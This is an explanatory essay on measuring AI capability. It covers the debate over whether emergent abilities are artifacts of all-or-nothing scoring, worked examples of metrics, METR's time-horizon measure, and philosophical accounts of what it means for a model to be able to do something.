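# Whether All-or-Nothing Task Success Is the Right Measure of an AI Capability

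## How a model's answers are scored, and how the scoring came into dispute

Researchers measure what an AI model can do by setting it tasks and scoring its answers. An all-or-nothing score counts each attempt as a success or a failure, and the model's success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. A partial-credit score gives an attempt more credit the closer it comes to the correct result, by some stated measure. As developers build larger models, the success rate on a task may stay near zero for a long stretch and then climb steeply, while a partial-credit score for the same answers improves a little with each increase in size.

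That difference became a controversy in the early 2020s. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear abruptly once language models grew large enough. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the scoring had produced many of these abrupt appearances. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the reply one of its two main-track awards for outstanding papers, from 13,300 submissions (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, 2023). Much of the argument concerned arithmetic, and a single sum, 6748 + 5836 = 12584, is enough to explain the main scores.

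### From tokens to scores

A language model reads and writes text in chunks called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. Models split numbers differently. Llama 3 8B treats "347" as one token, according to *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025), while Gemma 2 splits it into single digits. We assume here that each digit is a token, so the answer 12584 is five tokens long.

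The model writes one token at a time. Given "6748 + 5836 =", it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software running the model picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A model that tends to drop carries might give "1" a probability of 0.99, then "2" 0.95, then "5" 0.9. The tens digit should be "8", because 8 + 6 leaves a one to carry, but the model gives "7" 0.6 and "8" 0.35. The final "4" gets 0.9 after either digit. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model writes 12574.

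Exact match is an all-or-nothing score that requires the output to equal the target text. If the target is 12584, an output of 12574 scores zero, the same as a blank line. Token edit distance is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the output into the target, so lower is better. The distance for 12574 is 1, but it is also 1 for 92584, which is off by 80,000 instead of 10.

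To compute log-likelihood, the tester feeds in the correct answer token by token and records the probability the model gives each token, regardless of what the model would write itself. The product of the five probabilities is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.35 × 0.9, or about 0.27, which is the chance of getting 12584 if each token is drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of that number, about −1.32. Loss, or cross-entropy loss, is the same quantity with the sign reversed, usually averaged over the tokens, which gives 0.26 per token here. Training a language model consists largely of reducing this loss on huge amounts of text. A weaker version of the model that gave "8" a probability of only 0.05 would also write 12574, so exact match and edit distance would score the two versions the same. But the weaker version has only a 4% chance of producing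 the right answer, so its log-likelihood is lower, at −3.27.

Many benchmarks offer a choice of answers instead. Suppose the options are 12584, 12574, 11584 and 2584, the first is correct, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05. The multiple-choice grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so this model gets 0. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Here it is 0.36 + 0.2025 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.575. Lower is again better, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options gets 0.75. If 0.05 of probability moves from 12574 to 12584, the grade changes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score changes from 0.575 to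 0.475.

### The claim of sudden abilities

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of performance against scale, meaning the size of a model or the computation used to train it, the line stays near the level of random guessing until some threshold, then rises well above it.

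Arithmetic was a prominent example of scores jumping as models grew. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, includes a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), when the score jumped. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion. In their summary of the work, *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, Wei and Tay (2022) reported that no model improved smoothly on any of the three tasks they showed, including arithmetic.

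The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could not reliably add longer numbers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, reports that with a few worked examples in the prompt, the model got 100% of two-digit additions and 80.2% of three-digit additions right. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists its accuracy as 25.5% on four-digit additions and 9.3% on five-digit ones.

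A sudden gain in arithmetic is harmless, but the pattern worried people who think about safety. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) contrasted the smooth improvement of models in general with the abrupt appearance of particular skills. It warned that harmful capabilities might appear just as abruptly, after being absent from every smaller model a developer had tested.

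Wei and colleagues had recognized that the scoring might be partly responsible, because exact match on a long answer could make gradual improvement look sudden. They therefore measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump. On all six, the loss improved across the small models even while their official scores stayed near chance. But Wei and colleagues doubted that scoring explained everything, for two reasons. Many of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, which don't require the model to produce a long answer. And on three tasks with written answers, the jump still appeared under BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give credit for partial agreement with the target text.

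### How steady improvement becomes a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues began from a well-documented regularity: within a family of models, loss falls smoothly as the models grow. For illustration they let the loss per token follow a power law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. Since loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct token, that probability is

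p = exp(−loss) = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which creeps towards 1 as N increases.

If the correct answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it gets all of them right is p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). The token edit distance is roughly this number, but slightly higher because it also counts extra and missing tokens.

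| Chance p that a token is right | 5 tokens: fully right | 5 tokens: expected wrong | 50 tokens: fully right | 50 tokens: expected wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 | practically 0% | 25 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 | 8% | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 | 61% | 0.5 |

As per-token accuracy p rises, the expected number of wrong tokens falls linearly, but the success rate rises along a curve. On a 50-token answer, a model that gets 90% of tokens right gets the whole answer right about 0.5% of the time, while a model that gets 99% of tokens right does so about 61% of the time. A developer who tested only those two models could easily mistake the jump for a new ability.

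The same relation can be written in terms of loss as p^L = exp(−L × loss), so halving the loss raises the success rate to its square root. Repeated halvings raise a success rate of 1% to 10%, then 32%, then 56%. The first increase may well go unnoticed on a small test.

Test size is the second part of the explanation. A test of n problems cannot register a success rate between zero and 1/n. A model with p = 0.5 and five-token answers has a true success rate of 3%, but on a test of 20 problems it has about an even chance of getting none right and appearing to have no ability. The third part is that researchers have few large models to test, so the steep stretch of the curve may contain only one or two points.

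Errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote. The sum above needs two carries, and a model that drops one is more likely to drop the other and write 11574. When errors cluster like this, more answers contain no errors. In the extreme case, where a model gets every digit of a problem right or every digit wrong, an average p of 0.9 means a success rate of 90% instead of 59%, and the curve for whole answers is no steeper than the curve for single digits. How steep the success rate looks therefore depends on how errors cluster as well as on the length of the answer. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p) whether or not errors cluster.

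This account also addresses the two doubts that Wei and colleagues had raised. A multiple-choice question involves no long answer, but it is graded right or wrong, so a small shift in a model's probabilities can change the grade. BLEU compares runs of one, two, three and four words in the output with those in the target, then takes the geometric mean of the four match rates, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. A three-word output identical to its three-word target scores zero because it contains no run of four words. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both BLEU and a version of ROUGE dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly, but they ran no such simulation for BLEURT. A score that gives partial credit can therefore be far from smooth, and a jump that persists under BLEU is weaker evidence than it first appeared.

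### The evidence from 2023

The most direct test used GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT. Schaeffer and colleagues collected the models' answers to problems that involved multiplying two two-digit numbers or adding two four-digit numbers, then scored the same answers with two metrics. Under exact match, scores on targets of four or five digits showed the familiar flat line and steep rise. Under token edit distance, the improvement was gradual. Because the answers were identical, the models' behaviour cannot explain the difference between the graphs. However, OpenAI offered only four model sizes to the public at the time (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters), and the largest was 26 times the size of the next. Four points with such a large gap are weak evidence that any curve is smooth.

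They then generated more test problems to check whether the small models' accuracy was really zero. Every model in the family scored above chance on both tasks, even under exact match. Success also fell roughly geometrically as the target lengthened from one token to five, which is what p^L predicts.

GPT-3's older published scores fit less neatly. If we take sums of three-, four- and five-digit numbers to be four, five and six digits long, success rates of 80.2%, 25.5% and 9.3% imply a p of about 0.95, 0.76 and 0.67. Longer sums had more digits to get right, and each digit was also less likely to be right. So p depends on both the model and the kind of problem, and a value measured on short sums would have been a poor guide to long ones.

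Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results for models whose answers they could not collect. They first applied a statistic from the BIG-Bench project that divides the full range of a model family's scores by the typical step from one model size to the next. Scores of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% give a value of 3, while scores of 1%, 2%, 3% and 80% give 79. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence on this measure. They then used the hand-annotated examples from Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which lists 67 BIG-Bench tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact match.

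That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics. If most did, most jumps would turn up under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores one task under several metrics, and that the other metrics showed no jumps. They also argued that anyone who looks through enough combinations of task, metric and model family will find some jumps by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million. The figures they give (220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 families) multiply to only 88,000, but that is still enough for their argument to hold.

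LaMDA's outputs were available through BIG-Bench, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore them. They chose tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped under the multiple-choice grade and applied the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. This result matters more than the count of metrics because it compares two scores on the same tasks and models. It also covers the multiple-choice case, which Wei and colleagues had thought hardest to explain away.

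The last experiments ran the argument backwards. Nobody had reported abrupt abilities in image models, so Schaeffer and colleagues set out to make some:

- They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error shrank smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off shot up.
- They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily, and a sudden ability appeared once a success meant getting every character in a sequence right.
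- A similar all-correct rule produced a jump in an older kind of image network reading handwritten digits.

These experiments prove that the choice of score alone can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. Evidence for that has to come from the rescored GPT-3 and LaMDA results.

### What the reply left open

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some of the emergent abilities claimed so far for large language models appear to be mirages. They did not rule out emergent abilities altogether, and allowed that some abilities might arrive abruptly while others only seem to. They could not query several of the models in question, including Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They also conceded that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, which might themselves have a threshold, and they knew of no study that had tested whether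 they do.

Stanford HAI, an institute at the researchers' own university, publicized the work less carefully in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). The article quoted Schaeffer calling the criticized metrics "very harsh judges" and concluded that there was no need to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence. Rescored arithmetic problems, BIG-Bench tasks and a few small image networks do not support so broad a conclusion.

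The narrower lesson, that the choice of metric can make a capability seem to emerge suddenly, has lasted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, treats the metric as the first thing to check in any claim of emergence. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accepts that the choice of metric explains some reported cases, but not all, because some jumps also appear under continuous metrics.

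Addition is no longer much of a test. Baeumel and colleagues gave three-digit additions without carries to Llama 3 8B, which is smaller than the GPT-3 model at which the jump appeared, and it got every problem right. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontier models solve addition almost perfectly, even with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. The paper uses exact match to judge whether an answer is correct, and a measure of relative error to help compare models. The error measure is roughly the share of leading digits that a model gets right before its first mistake. If the answer is 12584, for example, 12574 earns credit for three digits and 92584 for none.

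Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates the case for partial credit with the sum 100 + 278, for which 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. The same article reports the reply from Wei and others that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. The two sides can agree on every output and every probability and still disagree about which score measures a model's ability to add.

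## Where a threshold enters a measurement

Suppose a tester gives a language model 100 faulty programs to repair. She has four decisions to make, and the argument over sudden abilities often runs them together:

- How to mark one attempt. She can pass a repair only if the program then works, or give some credit for a repair that comes close.
- How much one task demands. Some programs need a single change. Others need twenty, and still fail if one of the twenty is wrong.
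- What to average. She may run the model several times on each program, and she reports one success rate for the whole set.
- How to draw the result. She chooses what goes on each axis, and whether equal distances stand for equal amounts or equal multiples.

Marking an attempt right or wrong puts a threshold into the measurement. Requiring many correct steps makes the success rate climb more steeply, as in the p^L calculation. Averaging over varied tasks usually smooths out the climb. The same numbers can also look sudden or gradual depending on the axes.

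METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes a chain of steps from a collection of tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide up the problems. Debugging a complex system can be a truly long task, because each fix reveals problems that only someone who knows the earlier work can understand. A model that gets 99% of one-hour problems right scores about 99% on a set of 1,000, but it would finish a task that required 1,000 such successes in a row only about once in 23,000 tries.

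### One hurdle

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak illustrates the threshold with an athlete training to jump over a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump rises steadily, but her chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then increases sharply.

To make this exact, suppose her jumps vary around an average height m with a standard deviation s, following a bell curve. She clears the hurdle whenever a jump exceeds one metre, so with heights in metres

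P(clear) = Φ((m − 1)/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre. The table compares a consistent athlete with an erratic one.

| Average jump | Chance of clearing 1 m if s = 5 cm | Chance of clearing 1 m if s = 15 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 85 cm | 0.1% | 16% |
| 90 cm | 2% | 25% |
| 95 cm | 16% | 37% |
| 100 cm | 50% | 50% |
| 105 cm | 84% | 63% |
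| 110 cm | 98% | 75% |
| 115 cm | 99.9% | 84% |

Both athletes gain 5 cm per row and face the same hurdle. The consistent one goes from almost never clearing it to usually clearing it over a gain of 15 cm, while the erratic one's success rate rises gradually. So even for a single task, the steepness of the curve depends on how much performance varies between attempts, as well as on the pass mark.

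Statisticians call a quantity like jump height a latent score, meaning one that underlies the passes and failures. For a one-token answer from a language model, the score could be the log-probability of the right token minus that of the most probable wrong one. If the software always picks the most probable token, attempts don't vary, and the result changes from fail to pass as soon as the score becomes positive.

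Finding the latent score can be hard. Barak and colleagues trained networks on the parity problem, in which a network must work out whether certain positions in a string of ones and zeros contain an odd or even number of ones, without being told which positions matter. Both the error rate and the loss dropped abruptly during training, but the network's internal weights on the relevant positions improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues started from loss as their smooth quantity, so switching from right-or-wrong scoring to loss would not have removed the jump here. However, this jump occurred during training, not between smaller and larger models.

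Barak did not conclude that all emergent abilities are mirages. Reasoning often requires a sequence of correct steps, and before anyone has solved a task, people may not know how to break it into parts on which progress is predictable.

### A hundred hurdles

A benchmark contains tasks of varying difficulty. In a simple example, there are 100 tasks, each with a difficulty between 0 and 100, and a model passes a task whenever its skill exceeds the difficulty, with no partial credit and no luck. The success rate is then the share of tasks whose difficulty is below the model's skill.

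| Skill | Difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 100 | All difficulties between 58 and 62 | Half between 18 and 22, half between 78 and 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 30% | 0% | 50% |
| 50 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 59 | 59% | 25% | 50% |
| 61 | 61% | 75% | 50% |
| 70 | 70% | 100% | 50% |
| 90 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Every task in this table flips from fail to pass at a single skill level. But if the difficulties are evenly spread, the success rate rises by one percentage point for each point of skill. If all the difficulties are between 58 and 62, the success rate goes from 0% to 100% within four points of skill. If the difficulties form two clusters, the model appears to improve, stop improving and then improve again.

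The steepness of the curve at any level of skill is the density of tasks at that difficulty, which is a property of the test. An all-or-nothing score per attempt therefore doesn't imply a jump in the average, and a gradual rise in the average doesn't show that the model learned to do any particular task gradually.

Benchmarks made up of one kind of task seem the most likely to contain problems of similar difficulty. Four-digit additions resemble each other, so a model that learns to carry reliably will improve on many of them at once. Scores should improve more gradually on a benchmark whose tasks range from looking up a fact to a day of programming.

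Chance plays some part in real models' results. A 50% success rate could mean that a model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, or that it solves each task half the time. METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, fell between these two cases on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

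Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern in METR's data on 26 models and 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, repeated runs of one model on one task all passed or all failed. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and how long the task takes a human. The imaginary model with a fixed line for each task is crude, but it fits these results better than a model that tosses a coin on every task.

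### Zero out of 200

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 more arithmetic problems, they showed that a score of zero can hide a weak ability, which is called the floor effect. Suppose a model solves one task in 10,000. On a test of 200 items, the expected number of successes is 0.02, and the model has a 98% chance of scoring zero. A model that is a hundred times better, solving one task in 100, still has a 13% chance of scoring zero. A score of zero out of 200 is compatible with any true rate up to about 1.5%.

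Now suppose that each new model succeeds ten times as often as the last, with true rates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The expected numbers of successes on the test are 0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20. Most likely, the first two models score zero, the third gets a score that looks like noise, and the fourth appears to have a new ability. A logarithmic axis would show the true rates as a straight line, but it can't show the measured scores of zero, because zero has no logarithm.

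Testers can lower the floor without giving partial credit, but they would need about 30,000 items to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success from the one-in-10,000 model. Running the same 200 items many times is easier. It works if the model has a small chance of solving each item, but not if the model always solves a few rare tasks and the test contains none of them. Repeated runs in METR's data give the same result so often that new items are probably more useful than extra runs.

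### Redrawing the curve

Early readers of Schaeffer and colleagues raised an objection that applies to both sides. A researcher can redraw any curve that keeps rising as a straight line, or give a straight line a sudden bend, by stretching some parts of the vertical axis and squeezing others. The same model can therefore produce a smooth curve under one score and a sharp curve under another, so the shape of the curve alone can't prove whether an ability is gradual or sudden.

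For example, if we apply the inverse of Φ to the consistent athlete's success rates, they become −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is a straight line. If we instead plot 2 raised to the power of her height in centimetres, each gain of 5 cm multiplies the score by 32, and her steady progress appears to accelerate sharply.

The scale of the horizontal axis is also a choice. Windows on Theory notes that graphs of emergent abilities usually put training computation on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the success rate is 1% with one unit of computation, 10% with ten and 100% with a hundred. On an ordinary axis, these points form a straight line. On a logarithmic axis, they stay near the bottom and then turn sharply upwards.

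Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, traces the problem to the lack of a scale with equal units. One degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same improvement. Without such a scale, there is little basis for calling a new model a big leap or a small increment.

The objection has a limit, because redrawing the axis can't separate models with the same score, such as five models that all score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues did more than redraw the axis when they replaced exact match with token edit distance, which uses information in the outputs that exact match discards. The shape of the curve can't show whether that information reflects the same ability.

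Defenders of emergence reply that the people who built the benchmarks chose accuracy before they knew how scores would change with model size, so they can't have picked it to produce a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues chose edit distance later, for arithmetic problems on which accuracy had already jumped.

That is a good reason to suspect that the later choice was biased, but it doesn't mean that accuracy has equal units. Testers may have picked accuracy because it was easy to compute, and someone who had never heard of emergence might well want to give credit for a near miss. A fairer test would keep edit distance and the Brier score fixed, apply them to new models and new benchmarks, and see whether the curves stay smooth.

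### METR's time horizon

METR chose a scale in March 2025 and has been adding models to it since. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it typically takes a human with the relevant expertise, that a model completes half the time. METR calculates it in five steps:

1. It assembles tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic check that marks the result as a success or a failure.
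2. It pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates.
3. It runs the model about six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t: ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A larger α means an abler model, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length.
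5. It finds the length at which p is 50%. The log-odds are zero there, so log₂ t = α/β.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. METR reports that models are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, which succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take humans 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks that take them 25 minutes. Those two points determine the whole curve of success rate against task length. The odds of success fall by about 43% with each doubling of task length, so GPT-5 has a 64% chance on a task of 68 minutes and a 36% chance on one of 4 hours 34 minutes. Every run ended in a pass or fail, yet the curve falls gradually because tasks that take humans equally long vary a great deal in how hard they are for the model.

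The trend over time has also been steady, although its pace has changed. In the original data, which covered 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon among frontier models doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025, so it doubled almost five times in 20 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the current doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

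The redrawing objection applies here as well. METR's trend is a straight line because the vertical axis is logarithmic, so each doubling covers the same distance. But researchers can check whether equal multiples of human time represent equal gains. Nguyen and Fithian used the record of which models passed each task to estimate its difficulty for AI, then compared that difficulty with the time humans needed. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all.

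The difficulties here really are bunched. A small gain in ability moves a model across the whole flat stretch, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The overall trend remains after the correction. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, without converting them into hours, the rescaled points almost coincided with METR's.

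### From 50% to 80%

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the horizon considerably, by a factor of 5.5 for GPT-5. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, tdo gives 1 hour 32 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, a factor of 4.6. The trend changes much less, and METR describes the trends at the two thresholds as very similar.

This follows from the formula. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so log₂ t = (α − ln 4)/β, and the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^((ln 4)/β). If β is the same for every model, so is this factor, and on a logarithmic axis the line moves down without changing slope. At GPT-5's ratio, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about five hours. A model with the same 50% horizon but a curve that falls more gently would have a shorter 80% horizon.

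The threshold matters more for judging a single advance. Between o3 and GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew by about half and the 80% horizon by a quarter. The threshold matters even more at the extremes. If we extend GPT-5's curve to 99% success, the horizon is about half a minute. METR doesn't report a 99% figure because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

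Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that 80% horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's chart would lead people to expect. Naam extrapolates from the chart to 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, so OpenAI's estimate must be about 12 minutes. But METR's figure of up to 27 hours, published two months later, is for 50% success, so Naam's extrapolation was probably well above METR's measurements too. If the 80% horizon were five hours, it would still be 25 times OpenAI's estimate. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which changing the threshold would not remove.

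The horizons themselves are also uncertain, especially at the top of the scale. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tasks had become too easy to tell strong models apart, and METR warned that it could not use them to reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The November update added much longer tasks.

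The growth rate of METR's time horizons is less sensitive to errors in the human completion times than the horizons themselves are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human times in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

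METR's update also included work that no program can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers judge the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A measure that counted only whether a design was useful would still score the models at zero, but METR's graded ratings rose from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

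## How often a model must succeed to count as able

Suppose a newer model produces one useful evaluation design in twenty attempts. METR's staff could no longer score it at zero, but they would probably hesitate to say that it can design evaluations. Some might say that it sometimes can, and others would point out that someone has to read the nineteen useless designs. Saying that a model can do a task is a more general claim than reporting its success rate, and it depends on what counts as an attempt and how often attempts have to succeed.

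### What it means for a model to try

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have proposed a definition of capability for AI models. They start from the conditional analysis of human ability, which holds that a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) attributes the idea to David Hume and calls it the most prominent theory of its kind.

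To test whether a model has an ability, a tester first chooses what Harding and Sharadin call an operationalisation construct, which consists of a way to generate test questions and a success condition for judging each answer. For two-digit addition, each question is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if its output equals their sum. A tester who wanted to allow small errors would write a looser success condition, and would then be testing a slightly different ability.

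The tester also chooses the background conditions, which are everything outside the model that affects its output, such as the wording of the prompt and the method of picking tokens. Harding and Sharadin count a model as able to do a task if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. By this definition, a model that fails on a bare question but reliably succeeds when the prompt includes worked examples has the ability.

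"Trying" here doesn't require intentions. A model tries to add if addition is the best explanation of its output, and Harding and Sharadin suggest a test with two parts:

- If the tester changes the question in a way that matters, for example from 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, the output should change.
- If the tester changes only the wording, for example from "23 + 34" to "the sum of 23 and 34", the output should stay the same.

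If a model follows an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, it will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but it would also write 57 for 24 + 34. It is following the instruction instead of adding, so the correct answer is no evidence that it can add. A model that has memorised the answers to a benchmark would fail in a similar way on new questions.

The tester discards outputs that weren't attempts and calculates the success rate on the rest. If a model refuses 60 of 100 requests, attempts the other 40 and gets 36 right, its ordinary success rate is 36%, but its success rate when it tries is 90%. Harding and Sharadin think this distinction explains what safety training usually does. A trained model tries to produce hate speech far less often, but would still succeed if a cleverly worded prompt got it to try.

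Harding and Sharadin's test works poorly on erratic models. If a model sometimes drops carries and its tokens are picked at random according to their probabilities, it might answer 6748 + 5836 with 12574 under one wording and 12584 under another, although it was adding both times. Read literally, the test would discard both answers as non-attempts. The remaining answers would come mostly from questions on which the model was steady, so the measured success rate could be badly off for the models whose ability is most in doubt. A tester could avoid this by comparing the spread of answers over many runs. Harding and Sharadin present the test as only one option, and accept that some cases may require researchers to look inside the model.

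They put no number on "reliably". The more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability, and the level required depends on the task. For hate speech, even one situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern. They explain why a mere possibility of success can't be enough in general. A program that ignores its input and picks every token at random has some tiny chance of writing any text, including a correct proof of any theorem, so by that standard it would count as able to do everything.

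### One bullseye in twenty

Philosophers have argued over the same problem in people, often using darts players as examples. The encyclopedia describes Anthony Kenny's hopeless player, who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and can't repeat it. Kenny denied that this player has the ability to hit the bullseye. Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability. People have the simple ability to do anything they actually do, but intentional ability requires some control. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had only the simple ability to roll it.

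A player who hits the bullseye once in twenty throws is hard to classify. She usually misses when she tries, so the conditional analysis seems to imply that she can't do it. But a good golfer who misses an easy putt is also a problem for the analysis. She tried and failed, yet most people would say she had the ability, because she sinks most putts like that one.

In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) argues that a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. Her track record is evidence of that proportion, but the two can differ. Hitting a target once in twenty throws is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 0.1% and 25%. The proportion also depends on which situations are relevant, and will probably be lower if they include throws after an evening of drinking. On this point Jaster's theory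 is stricter than Harding and Sharadin's, which requires only one favourable set of conditions.

A low success rate can still reflect skill. In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2023) imagines a five-year-old named Susie who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. A player who hits it once in twenty throws succeeds fifty times as often because she is more skilled, even though she will probably miss her next throw.

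Abilities come in degrees, and Jaster grades them by reliability, which is how often a person succeeds, and achievement, which is how well she performs. For an archer trying to hit a target, usually only reliability matters. For a pianist, the quality of the playing usually matters more, and Jaster suggests giving each performance a value from 0 to 1, so a theory based on success rates can include partial credit. How to combine the values depends on the purpose. For a pianist, the best performance may count most, for an emergency doctor the worst, and for a fund manager the average. Jaster's theory therefore gives no general reason to prefer all-or-nothing scores, which suit tasks like hitting a target better than tasks like playing a sonata.

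Mandelkern argues that ability doesn't require a minimum success rate, at least on a single occasion. If Susie has a 0.1% chance of hitting the bullseye if she tries at 3 pm, people naturally say there is also a 0.1% chance that she will be able to hit it then. If ability required a much higher success rate, they should say the chance is zero. Mandelkern concludes that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it on that occasion. This may be why people read so much into one impressive output from a model. But Mandelkern also says that doing something once obviously doesn't show that a person can do it in general, and claims about what AI models can do are nearly always general.

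### The second cut-off

Jaster compares "able" with "tall". Height is a matter of degree, and whether a child counts as tall depends on whether the speaker has other children or basketball players in mind. Similarly, someone who has driven once or twice can truthfully say "I can drive" when a friend needs a car moved across an empty car park. If the car has to cross a crowded city, she can truthfully say "I can't drive", even though her skill is the same.

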